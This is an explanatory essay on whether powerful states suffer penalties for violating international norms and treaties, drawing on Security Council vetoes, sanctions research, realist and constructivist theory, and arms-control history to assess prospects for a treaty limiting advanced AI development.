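# Whether powerful states pay for breaking international norms, and what that means for controlling dangerous technology

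## What international norms are and what breaking one can cost

An international norm is a shared expectation among states about what conduct is acceptable, whether or not it is written into law. The best known include the norms against using chemical weapons, developing biological weapons, spreading nuclear weapons and taking another country's territory by force. States have broken all of these norms, and some violators were so powerful that other states found them hard to punish. Political scientists, diplomats and, more recently, people who work on artificial intelligence disagree about what to conclude from that. Some think norms and treaties cannot restrain a powerful state that wants a dangerous technology. Others think norms do restrain states, even though states sometimes break them, or that governments can design agreements that work without relying much on states to respect norms.

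### Norms, treaties, custom and voluntary commitments

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual scholarly definition of a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a ...". Because a norm defines what is appropriate, breaking one brings disapproval or stigma, not just the surprise that follows a broken habit, so governments that break norms tend to explain themselves. The paper gives the example of the United States, which kept land mines in South Korea in the 1990s and stayed outside the 1997 treaty banning them. It still gave reasons why Korea was a special case, which it would not have needed to do if there were no norm against mines.

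Finnemore and Sikkink also insist on measuring a norm's strength separately from the behaviour it is supposed to influence. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the good behaviour that the norm is meant to explain is also the proof of the norm. A related term, norm robustness, means how widely states still accept and follow a norm after someone has challenged or broken it.

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that join it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993, took effect in April 1997 and now binds the vast majority of states. A violation is conduct that breaks a norm or a treaty. A state that never joined a treaty, or that withdrew from it lawfully, has not violated it, even if other states object to the decision.

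Customary law binds states without a signature. Under the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019), a customary rule exists where states follow a widespread, representative and consistent practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation. The practice need not have lasted for any minimum period. A state can keep itself outside a new rule by objecting clearly and persistently while the rule is forming. A vote in an international organisation cannot create custom by itself. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, treats the ban on using chemical weapons as customary and therefore as binding on everyone. A government outside the Chemical Weapons Convention has no duty under the treaty to destroy its stocks, but it may not use them.

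Voluntary commitments carry no legal obligation. In a report by the UN GGE (2015), a group of government experts on computer security, states agreed on 11 non-binding norms. One is that a state should not knowingly support hacking that intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, found no record of a state explicitly opposing the 11 norms in the UN talks of 2021 to 2025, but states disagreed over whether voluntary norms are enough. Most, including the United States, Britain and Japan, wanted to put the existing norms into practice, while a smaller group that included Russia, Iran and Cuba pressed for new or legally binding rules. Voluntary codes sometimes help lead to treaties, but more than ten years after the report, the same 11 norms are still on the agenda of the permanent UN forum that began work in 2026.

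A single act can fall under several of these headings. If a member of the Convention fires a nerve-gas shell, it breaks a norm, a treaty and customary law at once. The legal form of a rule mostly affects which institutions are allowed to respond when it is broken, which doesn't mean that they will.

### Who can punish a state

There is no world police force to enforce international norms. Before anyone can punish a violation, someone has to notice it. Governments look for violations through verification, which means using inspections, sensors, records and intelligence to check whether a party is keeping an agreement. Someone must then establish publicly who was responsible, a step called attribution. A violator that can hide the act or obscure the evidence may never be punished.

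The UN Security Council has the widest legal power to punish states. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can order states to cut trade, transport and diplomatic ties with the offender. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can authorise force.

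Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any Security Council decision beyond procedure needs nine votes in favour, and a permanent member can veto it by voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle the dispute peacefully, but not when it is voting on sanctions or force, so a permanent member accused of aggression can veto its own punishment. Permanent members can also veto a country's suspension or expulsion from the UN, because the General Assembly can do either only on the Council's recommendation.

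This arrangement was deliberate. *Living with the Veto* (2026), by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, recounts how the great powers made the veto their condition for founding the UN in 1945. The League of Nations had faltered without the United States, and states understood that the major powers would want to block enforcement measures that might involve their own armies. At the founding conference, the American senator Tom Connally told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto and torn up the Charter, and then ripped up his own copy of the draft. The veto had a defensible reason, since a Council that could order force against a great power might start the war it existed to prevent. Changing the rule would require ratification by two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members.

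*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), updated to 7 April 2026, counts 156 vetoes by the Soviet Union and Russia, 94 by the United States, 30 by the United Kingdom, 22 by China and 18 by France. The United Kingdom and France have cast none since 1990. Such counts leave out drafts that nobody put to a vote because a veto was certain, and cases where a permanent member gets its way without a veto. In October 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reported that Russia had vetoed an American draft on that territory. Russia's rival text then won only three votes, so the United States did not need to veto it.

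A veto can also protect another state. On 17 September 2026 the Council voted on keeping the expert panel that helps monitor sanctions on Iran. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), eleven members voted yes and two abstained, but the proposal failed because Russia and China voted no. Russia argued that the legal basis for the sanctions had expired, while Western envoys accused both countries of shielding Iran. Because a state without a veto can be protected by states that have one, as Iran was, it makes sense to define a powerful state broadly, as one that can block or retaliate against punishment through military strength, economic weight, a Security Council veto or a protector that has any of these.

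Since 2022 the General Assembly has called a meeting after each Security Council veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) describes the meeting held two weeks after the Iran vote. The Assembly can embarrass a permanent member and recommend action by others, but it cannot order sanctions.

States can do a good deal without the Council. The Charter preserves the right of individual and collective self-defence against armed attack, so a victim and its allies may fight back while the Council is deadlocked. Single states and groups such as the European Union can also impose their own sanctions, but they do so selectively. Erickson (2019), in *Punishing the violators?*, found that severe human rights abuse, conflict, nuclear weapons development and support for terrorism all tend to attract economic sanctions and arms embargoes, but that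 these measures are infrequent compared with violations. Governments spare countries they value as partners, and other governments seem to accept this as a legitimate limit on enforcement. This favours any state with many customers and allies, whether or not it has a seat on the Council.

Some treaties have their own oversight bodies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, can investigate, publish findings, suspend a member's rights and refer grave cases to the UN. The International Court of Justice rules on disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and UN members agree to obey its judgments in their own cases. But if the losing state ignores a judgment, the UN Charter leaves the winner to take the matter to the Security Council, where the veto applies again. Criminal courts can pursue individual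 officials, but only if someone can arrest them.

Last, any government can trust the violator less. Without needing anyone else's vote, it can refuse to share technology, demand stricter terms in the next negotiation or stay away from the violator's summits.

### Five kinds of penalty

A penalty is any harm that others inflict on a state because it violated a norm. Sorting penalties into five kinds lets readers compare very different cases.

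| Kind | What it includes | What a Security Council veto can block |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Strikes, blockades, armed resistance, weapons for the victim | Force under UN authority, but not self-defence or states acting alone |
| Economic | Trade bans, frozen assets, export controls, lost aid | Sanctions binding on all UN members, but not those of single states or groups |
| Diplomatic | Expelled diplomats, formal condemnation, lost seats or voting rights | Suspension or expulsion from the UN, but not measures in most other bodies |
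| Legal | Rulings against the state, prosecution of its officials | Council enforcement of a World Court judgment, but not the judgment |
| Reputational | Lost trust, public stigma, worse terms in later deals | Nothing |

Under this definition, a measure counts as a penalty only if it was imposed because of the violation. Governments often sanction a rival for several reasons at once, and some of those sanctions would have been imposed anyway. Penalties also differ in size. A travel ban on ten officials and an embargo on a country's oil are both sanctions, but only the embargo is likely to seriously affect the government's finances. The size of a penalty should be compared with what the violator gained, or expected to gain, by breaking the rule.

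Damage to a state's reputation is the hardest penalty to measure. Formal condemnation leaves a voting record, but lost trust shows up years later, if at all, when another government declines a deal. Analysts can therefore easily miss this damage or see it where there is none.

### Hurting, stopping and deterring

People who argue over whether punishment "worked" often mean different things. One may mean that the violator was worse off, another that it stopped, and a third that other states decided against copying it. These results don't always occur together. Imagine a government that uses a banned weapon in a civil war. Foreign banks freeze its leaders' money, but the leaders carry on, so the penalty hurt them without stopping them. A neighbouring government that was considering the same weapon sees this and drops the idea. Suppose instead that the first government gives up the weapon in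 return for trade and recognition. The violation has stopped, but the violator has lost little, and the neighbour may decide that violations are a good way to get similar offers.

Each result needs different evidence. Economic damage appears in trade figures. Observers can usually see whether a violator stopped, but it may have stopped because it won or ran out of the weapon. Deterrence is the hardest to show, because when it works there is no violation to observe.

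Even a weak penalty may help deter violations. *The Future of International Norms*, a forecast by the National Intelligence Council, which advises the US intelligence agencies, reports a view among scholars that norms decay more readily when the international community fails to condemn violations than when states commit them. On that view, condemnation still has a purpose when the violator ignores it, because it is aimed at everyone else. The claim describes a tendency, and individual cases can be evidence against it.

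### Three claims that can come apart

The sceptical argument about norms and dangerous technology joins three claims:

1. Powerful states that break norms pay little.
2. Therefore norms do not restrain powerful states.
3. Therefore nobody should entrust the control of dangerous technology to norms.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. One can check whether powerful violators face light penalties by looking in the record of each case for the five kinds of penalty. To conclude from light penalties that norms do not restrain powerful states, one must also assume that the only thing that could hold such a state back is fear of the penalties seen in cases where someone broke the rule.

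One problem with this premise is a selection effect, in which the cases we observe differ systematically from those we don't. Known violators are the states that were willing to accept punishment or expected to escape it. States that held back for fear of punishment leave no case to study, so judging norms by their violators can understate how well the norms deter. Erickson cites research on nuclear proliferation in which the threat of American sanctions reduced the number of cases that needed punishing.

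States may also comply for reasons other than fear of material punishment. Erickson's other main finding is that violations stay rare even though sanctions are infrequent. She takes this to suggest that something else encourages compliance, perhaps social pressure among governments that keep dealing with one another. Finnemore and Sikkink describe norms so deeply absorbed that nobody remarks when states follow them. A norm can also partly restrain a state, so that it breaks the rule less often, on a smaller scale or only in secret.

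This is enough to invalidate the inference, but not to show that norms restrain powerful states. Violations could be rare because most governments have no use for the forbidden thing or cannot afford it, and a pattern among states in general may not hold for the few that can withstand punishment. A sceptic can fairly add that strong states are least reliable in following norms when the stakes are highest. The inference also fails in the other direction, since a state may suffer heavy consequences for a violation and continue anyway because it values the gain more than the loss.

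A norm that works well by ordinary standards could be hopeless for a technology where one violation does irreversible harm. A norm against a weapon that kills on a smaller scale can be broken several times and still be worth having. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five states could each build some forbidden technology, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any given year, independently of the rest. The chance that all five keep the rule for twenty years is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent.

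Even if norms restrain strong states very little, governments may still be able to control a dangerous technology through agreements that depend on verification and on each side's interest in keeping them. Rejecting norms also leaves the problem of what to use in their place, and an unreliable rule may still be better than an arms race.

Advanced AI does not yet have much of a norm to test. A chart published with the intelligence forecast, ODNI's *Outlook for International Norm Compliance*, lists arms control and nonproliferation among the norms at highest risk of weakening. It places AI and lethal autonomous weapons among those still in early development, which are not formally codified or widely agreed. In the forecast itself, ODNI expects major powers to keep upholding norms that benefit them mutually, including preventing further nuclear proliferation. The Security Council has done little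 on AI so far, and Security Council Report (2026) described its engagement as sporadic, uneven and politically contested. Most of the evidence about how powerful states treat rules on dangerous technology must therefore come from older weapons.

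## The case that powerful violators pay little and will not be restrained

Scepticism about international rules is much older than the worry about AI, but it now extends to proposals for an AI treaty. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that only a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware that trains and runs the most advanced AI systems can address the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argued that closing a single company or one country's data centres would not change the overall course. Some people who share his fear of the technology think such a treaty would fail, and they give six reasons.

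### Six objections to an AI treaty

Sceptics argue from the record that international law is largely a fiction once the interests of strong states diverge. North Korea joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and built them anyway, and Russia invaded Ukraine after promising in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994 to respect its borders. Sceptics conclude that a treaty stops only governments that had little desire to do what it forbids. Defenders of treaties answer that 21 years passed between North Korea's joining and its first test, which is a long time for a motivated government to wait. They add that police leave many domestic laws unenforced, and nobody concludes from this that a country has no legal system. That comparison has limits, because Russia, unlike a domestic criminal, can veto UN Security Council action against itself.

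Sceptics credit fear, not any treaty, with preventing nuclear war during the Cold War, since neither superpower expected to come out of one in good shape. A race to superintelligence looks different to many of the people running it, because they think whoever finishes first might win so completely that nobody could retaliate. Sceptics may well grant that this belief is wrong, and that an uncontrollable AI would be a disaster for its builder too, but governments act on the payoffs they perceive. The treaty's advocates also start from perceived payoffs. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that if most of the world understood superintelligence to be suicidal, rogue governments would have much less reason to cheat, because they don't want to die either. Both camps therefore think a lot depends on persuasion,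 but they disagree about whether it can succeed. Persuasion is also harder because advanced AI is expected to make its owners a lot of money, while nuclear arsenals are expensive to maintain.

Sceptics think the necessary agreement about AI's danger is unlikely. Hundreds of scientists have called AI an extinction risk, but many others reject the idea. Scientists did reach a consensus on climate change, and in the sceptics' view most governments still did little of substance because they benefited from ignoring it. Conclusive evidence of AI's danger might also arrive too late to use. One reply is that national security officials don't wait for scientists to agree and may react strongly to a disaster that is merely possible. That is plausible, but they may also react to the unproven danger that a rival is ahead.

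Sceptics also doubt the states that would enforce the rules. They say governments habitually make the strongest commitment they can, retreat partway and call the result a success. A treaty that threatens air strikes on illegal data centres can deter violations only if its members believe the threat would be carried out, even against a nuclear power. Defenders cite the decades of sanctions on Iran, but Iran had no nuclear arsenal to deter the states imposing them.

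Sceptics also expect governments to find AI training easier to hide than uranium enrichment, though defenders dispute this. Sceptics conclude that a flawed treaty could be worse than none, because the most cautious laboratories would stop work while governments willing to cheat would continue in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The strength of this argument depends on how far behind the cheaters start and how long they can go unnoticed. A state that must buy chips in bulk, recruit foreign scientists and run a programme for ten years could be detected at many points.

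There may also never be a treaty to enforce. Some pessimists think the obstacle is a small number of US officials and executives who believe they are winning and see no reason to stop. Better enforcement would not restrain a government that refuses to join.

### What a violator expects to lose

Much of the sceptics' case is a comparison between what a state gains from a violation and what it expects to pay. A simple model sets this out. A state breaks the rule if

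gain > chance of attribution × chance that others act × penalty

Suppose a strong state and a weak state face the same law and the same nominal penalty. Either would gain 100 from a violation, and the penalty, if imposed, would mean a loss of 300. The chance that the violation is attributed is 0.9 for both. If it is attributed to the strong state, the chance that others act is only 0.2, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.2 × 300 = 54. It expects a net gain of 46 and goes ahead. For the weak state, the chance that others act is 0.8, so its expected loss is 216 and the violation isn't worth it.

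Better inspections barely help here, because the strong state would expect to lose only 60 even if attribution were certain. To deter it, others would have to raise the penalty above about 555 or the chance that they act above 37 per cent. The state would also be deterred if its gain fell below 54, and advocates of an AI treaty hope that fear of superintelligence will reduce the gain enough. The model assumes, as the sceptics do, that states comply only because they expect to be punished otherwise, so it does not test that assumption.

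The result depends most on the 0.2, and realism, which explains world politics by competition for power, offers reasons why it should be low. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) assumes that no authority stands above states, every state can hurt others, none can be certain of another's intentions, all want to survive, and all plan strategically. He infers that states will fear each other, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals. He sees no mechanism for punishing an aggressor except "the possible self-interest of third parties". He argues that institutions, by which he means the rules states negotiate for cooperating and competing, mostly reflect the distribution of power and have "minimal influence on state behavior".

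Mearsheimer also argues that rivals struggle to reach agreements because each worries that the other will cheat or will gain more from the deal, even if both gain something. Cheating is most dangerous in military affairs, because a new weapon can shift the balance quickly enough for the cheater to inflict a decisive defeat. Yet he accepts that the superpowers signed arms control agreements during the Cold War. He writes that such deals are possible when they roughly match the distribution of power and address the fear of cheating. Under realism, then, rivals of similar strength could reach an AI agreement, but nobody could rely on their respect for the agreement to make them comply.

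Mearsheimer's critics asked why governments put so much effort into institutions if they hardly matter. He blamed American policymakers' hostility to realism. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, found this "collective delusion" hard to square with realism's dominant role in policy discussions. Ruggie (1995) recalled that American leaders after 1945 had institutional aims when they backed the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them despite realist opposition each time. This is good evidence that a very powerful government thought institutions useful, but weaker evidence that institutions ever stopped such a government from doing something it badly wanted to do.

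Realists have more trouble explaining why a strong state breaks one norm and keeps another. *Norms, Norm Violations, and IR Theory* (Romaniuk and Grice, 2018) discusses the American practice of killing suspected terrorists with drones. A realist who treats norms as excuses for self-interest can explain the killings when the strategic benefit is large, but not so easily when it is small. The paper also mentions a domestic explanation, that a president who ended the programme would lose a lot of support among voters for seeming to leave Americans unprotected. If so, the "gain" in the model includes political survival at home, and foreign governments can do little about that part.

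### Why nobody wants to do the punishing

Sanctions cost the states that impose them, but the benefits go to everyone who wanted the violation stopped. Suppose ten states want it stopped, and each can join the sanctions at a cost of 4 in lost trade. Each state that joins produces a benefit of 6, spread evenly over all ten, so a state acting alone gets back 0.6 and loses 3.4 overall. If all ten joined, each would pay 4, receive 6 and finish 2 ahead. But a state that stayed out while the other nine joined would pay nothing and receive 5.4. Each state does better by staying out whatever the others do, so none of them joins, even though each would be better off if all did.

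The result changes if one state has an unusually large stake. A neighbour that fears the next attack might receive 5 of the 6 units of benefit from punishment, and it would then give up the 4 units needed to punish without waiting for other states to join. This fits Mearsheimer's remark about third parties, since punishment depends on whether some state happens to care enough.

A strong violator can retaliate against states that sanction it. In *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power*, Claas Mertens studied how often this happens, using 1,412 episodes of threatened or imposed sanctions from 1945 to 2005. In about a fifth of them, the sender was a state or coalition materially weaker than its target. Mertens counted a response as retaliation if the target imposed sanctions on the sender within 365 days, and estimated the risk of retaliation for senders of different relative size, with and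 without the support of an international organisation.

| Sender's economy compared with the target's | Risk of retaliation without an organisation's support | Risk with support |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times as large | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third as large | 12.2% | 1.7% |

Averaged over all cases, an organisation's support for sanctions was associated with a fall of 3.8 percentage points in the likelihood of retaliation. Mertens suggests this is because an organisation helps its members act together and signals that more of them may join if the target escalates, and because its approval makes the sanctions look legitimate, so retaliating would do more harm to the target's reputation. In 2015, for example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions on the United States over its labelling rules. The United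 States did not retaliate, although its economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined.

To apply these risks to the ten-state example, suppose that retaliation costs its victim 20, an invented figure. At a risk of 12.2 per cent, the expected cost of joining the sanctions rises from 4 to 6.44. That is more than the 6 each state would receive if everybody joined, so even perfect coordination would not make the sanctions worthwhile. At 1.7 per cent, the cost rises only to 4.34, and acting together is worthwhile again. Each state would still prefer the others to impose the sanctions, so an organisation also has to get its members to commit themselves jointly.

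Mertens's finding counts against the idea that weaker states can never risk punishing a stronger one, but it has limits. Organisations may choose to support sanctions where retaliation was already unlikely. The extra protection for weaker states held up when Mertens tried to correct for this in several ways, but the general benefit for all states imposing sanctions became statistically uncertain in one check that followed the same pairs of states over time. The data end in 2005 and count only sanctions as retaliation, not military threats. Mertens's examples of retaliation come from disputes over matters such as beef, gas supplies and subsidies for aircraft makers, where far less is at stake than in a race for a decisive weapon. A powerful state can also obstruct the organisations that provide this protection. Permanent members of the Security Council can use their veto, and the United States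 has paralysed WTO appeals since 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges.

### What repeated dealings can sustain

A state that deals with the same partners year after year can lose more than a single fine if it cheats. It will comply if its one-off gain from cheating is no larger than the present value of the cooperation it would forfeit. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 a year and the state values each future year at 95 per cent of the year before it. The present value of losing it for ever, starting next year, is 10 × 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 190, so the state would not cheat for a gain of 100.

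The result depends on how long the partners punish the cheat and how much its leader values the future. If the partners forgive it after two years, the loss is only about 18.5, far less than the gain of 100. They would have to keep up the punishment for fifteen years before the loss exceeded the gain. If the leader values each year at only 80 per cent of the year before, the loss from even a permanent break is just 40. The calculation also assumes that the cheat will still need its partners afterwards. A government that expects superintelligence to protect it from any retaliation has no such loss to fear, which is why sceptics give so much weight to the belief that the winner of an AI race takes everything.

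Two American law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, built a general theory on reasoning of this kind. *Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* restates the central claim of their 2005 book, that treaties and customs arise from states rationally pursuing their interests, given what they believe about the interests and power of others. They argue that international law has to be consistent with states' interests, or "incentive-compatible", which severely limits what it can achieve. They acknowledge that the claim is deliberately reductive, since they wanted to see how much behaviour a simple assumption could explain. Their earlier article, *A Theory of Customary International Law*, examined the rules on neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and maritime jurisdiction. They found that most of the supposed rules reflected a coincidence of interest,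 with each state doing what suited it anyway, and they attributed the rest to repeated dealings between pairs of states or to coercion.

Posner and Sykes, in *Economic Foundations of International Law*, start from similar assumptions and conclude that, without a world government, international law must be self-enforcing, so states have to believe that others will retaliate if they break it. Governments can sometimes meet that condition. A critic on the blog Crooked Timber, in *International Law Again, Part II*, went further and argued that self-interest could support most of the cooperation that enthusiasts for international law want. The argument rests on a result known as the folk theorem, under which almost any outcome can be stable when players meet repeatedly with no known end, provided each does at least as well as it could guarantee for itself. The critic is right that the theory doesn't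 imply scepticism about international law. But the theorem also allows bad outcomes to be stable, so it doesn't assure that states will settle on a good one.

States keep most of their treaties most of the time, which may seem odd if sceptics are right. Scholars sometimes called the managerial school took this high rate of compliance as a sign that enforcement hardly matters, and traced most breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member finds that orchestras whose rehearsals the board has cut by 75 per cent make no more mistakes than the others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that those orchestras switched to easier music. States also choose what they commit to, so a spotless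 record may only mean that the treaty required very little.

Downs and colleagues focus on a treaty's depth, which they define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefit. With the same 95 per cent discount as above, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of ending it for ever can protect a cut of no more than 37.19 per cent.

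Their reading of American arms control since 1945 partly supports the suspicion. The first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. Its successor in 1979 allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The START agreement removed about 40 per cent of the warheads it covered, but it came as the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody can say what Moscow would have built without it.

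Downs and colleagues concluded that deep agreements need stronger enforcement, not that they are impossible, and one of their examples is encouraging. From 1954 to 1978, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but ships exceeded the limits by three to thirty times. Governments then required special ballast tanks, which port inspectors could check, and allowed ports to detain ships without them, costing the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Great powers are harder to penalize than tanker owners, but compliance improved here because governments redesigned the rule, not because owners came to respect it more.

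### Weapons without a ready substitute

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. If that is right, states gave up little in the famous successes of arms control, and those successes are weak evidence about whether states would hold back on advanced AI.

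They test the claim on three treaties that seem to contradict it. The major powers gave up biological weapons in the 1970s, but these weapons could harm the user's own side, and nuclear weapons did the same job better. British analysts had judged that biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned stationing nuclear weapons in space, where few planners thought them useful, and did not limit their development. The 1972 treaty on missile defences restricted systems that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States lawfully withdrew once the technology began to look viable.

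Other arms treaties are stronger candidates for counterexamples to this claim. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships when they were still the main measure of naval power, and specialists quoted by Downs and colleagues regard it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made. It shows that great powers will sometimes limit a weapon they value highly, but they kept fleets of battleships, and they cheated. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further and abolished a whole class of ground-launched weapons, but both sides still had missiles on submarines and aircraft. The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the best counterexample, because major powers accepted international inspections, but armies still had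 explosives and the strongest states had nuclear weapons.

These cases don't refute the claim, but it is weaker than it sounds. Nearly every weapon has some partial substitute, so a defender of the claim can explain away almost any counterexample unless someone defines in advance what counts as "ready". Weapons with no substitute at all are very rare. Nuclear weapons are the obvious example, and a rule drawn largely from them could easily fail for the next technology.

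Still, there is reason to expect the pattern to continue. A major power cannot give up a weapon and rely on a stronger protector, as a small state can. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that major powers much prefer agreements that keep a technology away from others. Such agreements preserve their lead and need less intrusive inspection. Cheating also does less damage, since a tenth nuclear power would upset the balance much less than the first one did. A treaty that binds the leading states themselves works only if inspectors discover a violation early enough for others to stop it. If a secret project takes six months to succeed and inspectors take eight to find it, the violator will by then be strong enough to refuse the penalty.

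Whether advanced AI has a substitute is partly a technical question. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a future in which developers learn to make some class of AI systems reliably do what their creators intend. Governments could use those systems as the substitute, and might see little reason to build riskier ones for a modest increase in capability. If the riskier systems still offered a large advantage, a treaty against them would require major powers to give up that advantage, which they have not clearly done before.

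## The case that norms restrain states even when they are broken

Sceptics model a state as weighing what it gains from a violation against the punishment it expects afterwards. Defenders of norms think much of the restraint happens earlier, while a government is deciding what to do and finding people to do it. They usually start from the American lawyer Louis Henkin's remark, in *How Nations Behave*, that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. That proves little by itself because, as Downs and colleagues objected, states may mostly sign up to rules that are easy to follow. Defenders need to show how a norm could change what a strong state does when the rule is inconvenient.

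Wiener (2003) places Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the best-known members of the managerial school, among scholars who ask why states comply when no institution imposes sanctions. In *On Compliance* (1993), they attribute compliance largely to routine. A government negotiates a treaty for years and rarely signs one that ignores its interests. Its ministries then write regulations and train staff assuming the state will comply. Repeatedly reconsidering that decision would take a lot of work, so compliance becomes the default. When a state falls short, Chayes and Chayes prefer reporting duties, technical help and persistent questioning by treaty partners to sanctions, which they consider costly and too rare to rely on. Their approach is convincing for a government that lacks money or misreads a vague clause, but it offers much less against one that has decided to cheat.

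Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states want, go further and argue that a norm can eventually change a government's goals, as well as the penalties it expects for breaking the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in this process. Campaigners first persuade some governments to adopt the norm. Once roughly a third of states have done so, many others follow quickly, partly because they want to look respectable. In the last stage, officials absorb the norm so thoroughly that they stop debating it.

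### How a norm can hold back a powerful government

A norm can keep leaders from even considering a forbidden option. Nina Tannenwald, who developed the idea of a "nuclear taboo", described a prohibition that people take for granted. But the early history of nuclear weapons fits this description badly. Goddard and Larkin (2025) note in *Nuclear Shibboleths* that Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War, and that advisers gave Kennedy a plan in the 1961 Berlin crisis whose last phase was general nuclear war. Tannenwald herself writes that many officials thought atomic weapons could stop China's counteroffensive in Korea, and that Eisenhower held back because of how people at home and abroad would react. If so, the norm made nuclear use politically damaging long before it made it unthinkable. Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation because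 China had no nuclear weapons at the time, though its Soviet ally did.

A leader who wants the forbidden option still needs other people to carry it out. Lawyers can refuse to approve it, officers can ask for written orders, and officials can delay, leak or resign. Goddard and Larkin cite Reid Pauly's research on Cold War wargames, in which members of the American elite worried about both retaliation and a reputation as warmongers. The evidence is only suggestive, because a wargame can't show whether the same people would have refused a real order from a president.

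If the government goes ahead, it may do so in secret, which usually makes the violation smaller. In the sceptics' example, a strong state broke the rule because it stood to gain 100 and expected to lose only 54. If it works in secret instead, it can't train troops openly or threaten anyone with the weapon, so its gain falls to 50. Secrecy also lowers the chance of attribution from 0.9 to 0.5, which reduces the state's expected loss to 0.5 × 0.2 × 300 = 30. The state still breaks the rule, but its net gain is 20 instead of 46.

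These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem for the sceptics. A state that cared only about the penalties in the model would act openly and keep the 46. If it hides anyway, it must expect open defiance to bring further harm, such as a harsher response or the loss of its allies' cooperation or its own officials' loyalty. Secret programmes can still be dangerous, because for some technologies a hidden project might be nearly as useful as an open one.

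Allies and voters may also withdraw their support. An American planning document quoted by Schwartz (2024) predicted that many Americans would doubt the justice of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and that a larger share of people in other countries would, particularly in Western Europe. Yet Schwartz found the American public surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allied or partner countries, so people in allied countries may be more forgiving of a violation than this part of the theory requires.

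Norms restrain states best when people can easily recognise the forbidden act. An officer ordered to fire a nerve-gas shell knows what it is, but an engineer asked to train a somewhat larger AI model may see nothing unusual in the request.

### Why a breach does not refute a norm

Constructivists argue that a norm can survive being broken, unlike a physical law that predicts metal expands when heated, for which one piece that shrinks is a serious problem. People drive drunk every night, and nobody concludes that the rule against it has disappeared. People judge whether the rule still holds by how others respond and whether the driver makes excuses. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, uses Friedrich Kratochwil's term and calls norms "counterfactually valid".

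Constructivists therefore treat excuses as evidence that a norm still restrains states. After the unrest of May 1968, France imposed emergency restrictions on imports and asked its trading partners for sympathy and understanding. They gave it, although trade law provided no real basis for the restrictions. Constructivists see a government that accepted the rule, asked for an exception and left the rule in place for the future, whereas counting violations would show only that France broke a rule and went unpunished.

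Chemical weapons provide a harder test. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague renounced shells designed to spread poison gas, before armies had any worth using. Both sides then used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. The norm survived even this violation by great powers. States banned the use of chemical weapons again in 1925, and in the Second World War the main powers in Europe kept large stocks but did not use them on the battlefield against each other. Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, traced part of this restraint to a stigma that drew on a much older revulsion against poison. Fear of retaliation in kind and the difficulty of using gas also explain some of it. Armies had also prepared poorly for gas warfare, though the stigma may be part of the reason they neglected it.

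A violator's justification can also damage a norm. Carpenter discusses Ryder McKeown's argument that the United States under George W. Bush not only violated the norm against torture but also tried to recast a humanitarian issue as a security one. She found his evidence thin because he relied heavily on the apathy of the American public, when the reaction of other governments mattered more. But she agreed that claiming a norm no longer applies is different from breaking it and denying having done so. The American case is difficult to classify even on those terms, because defenders of the interrogation methods said the methods were not torture, which left the prohibition in place but narrowed what it covered.

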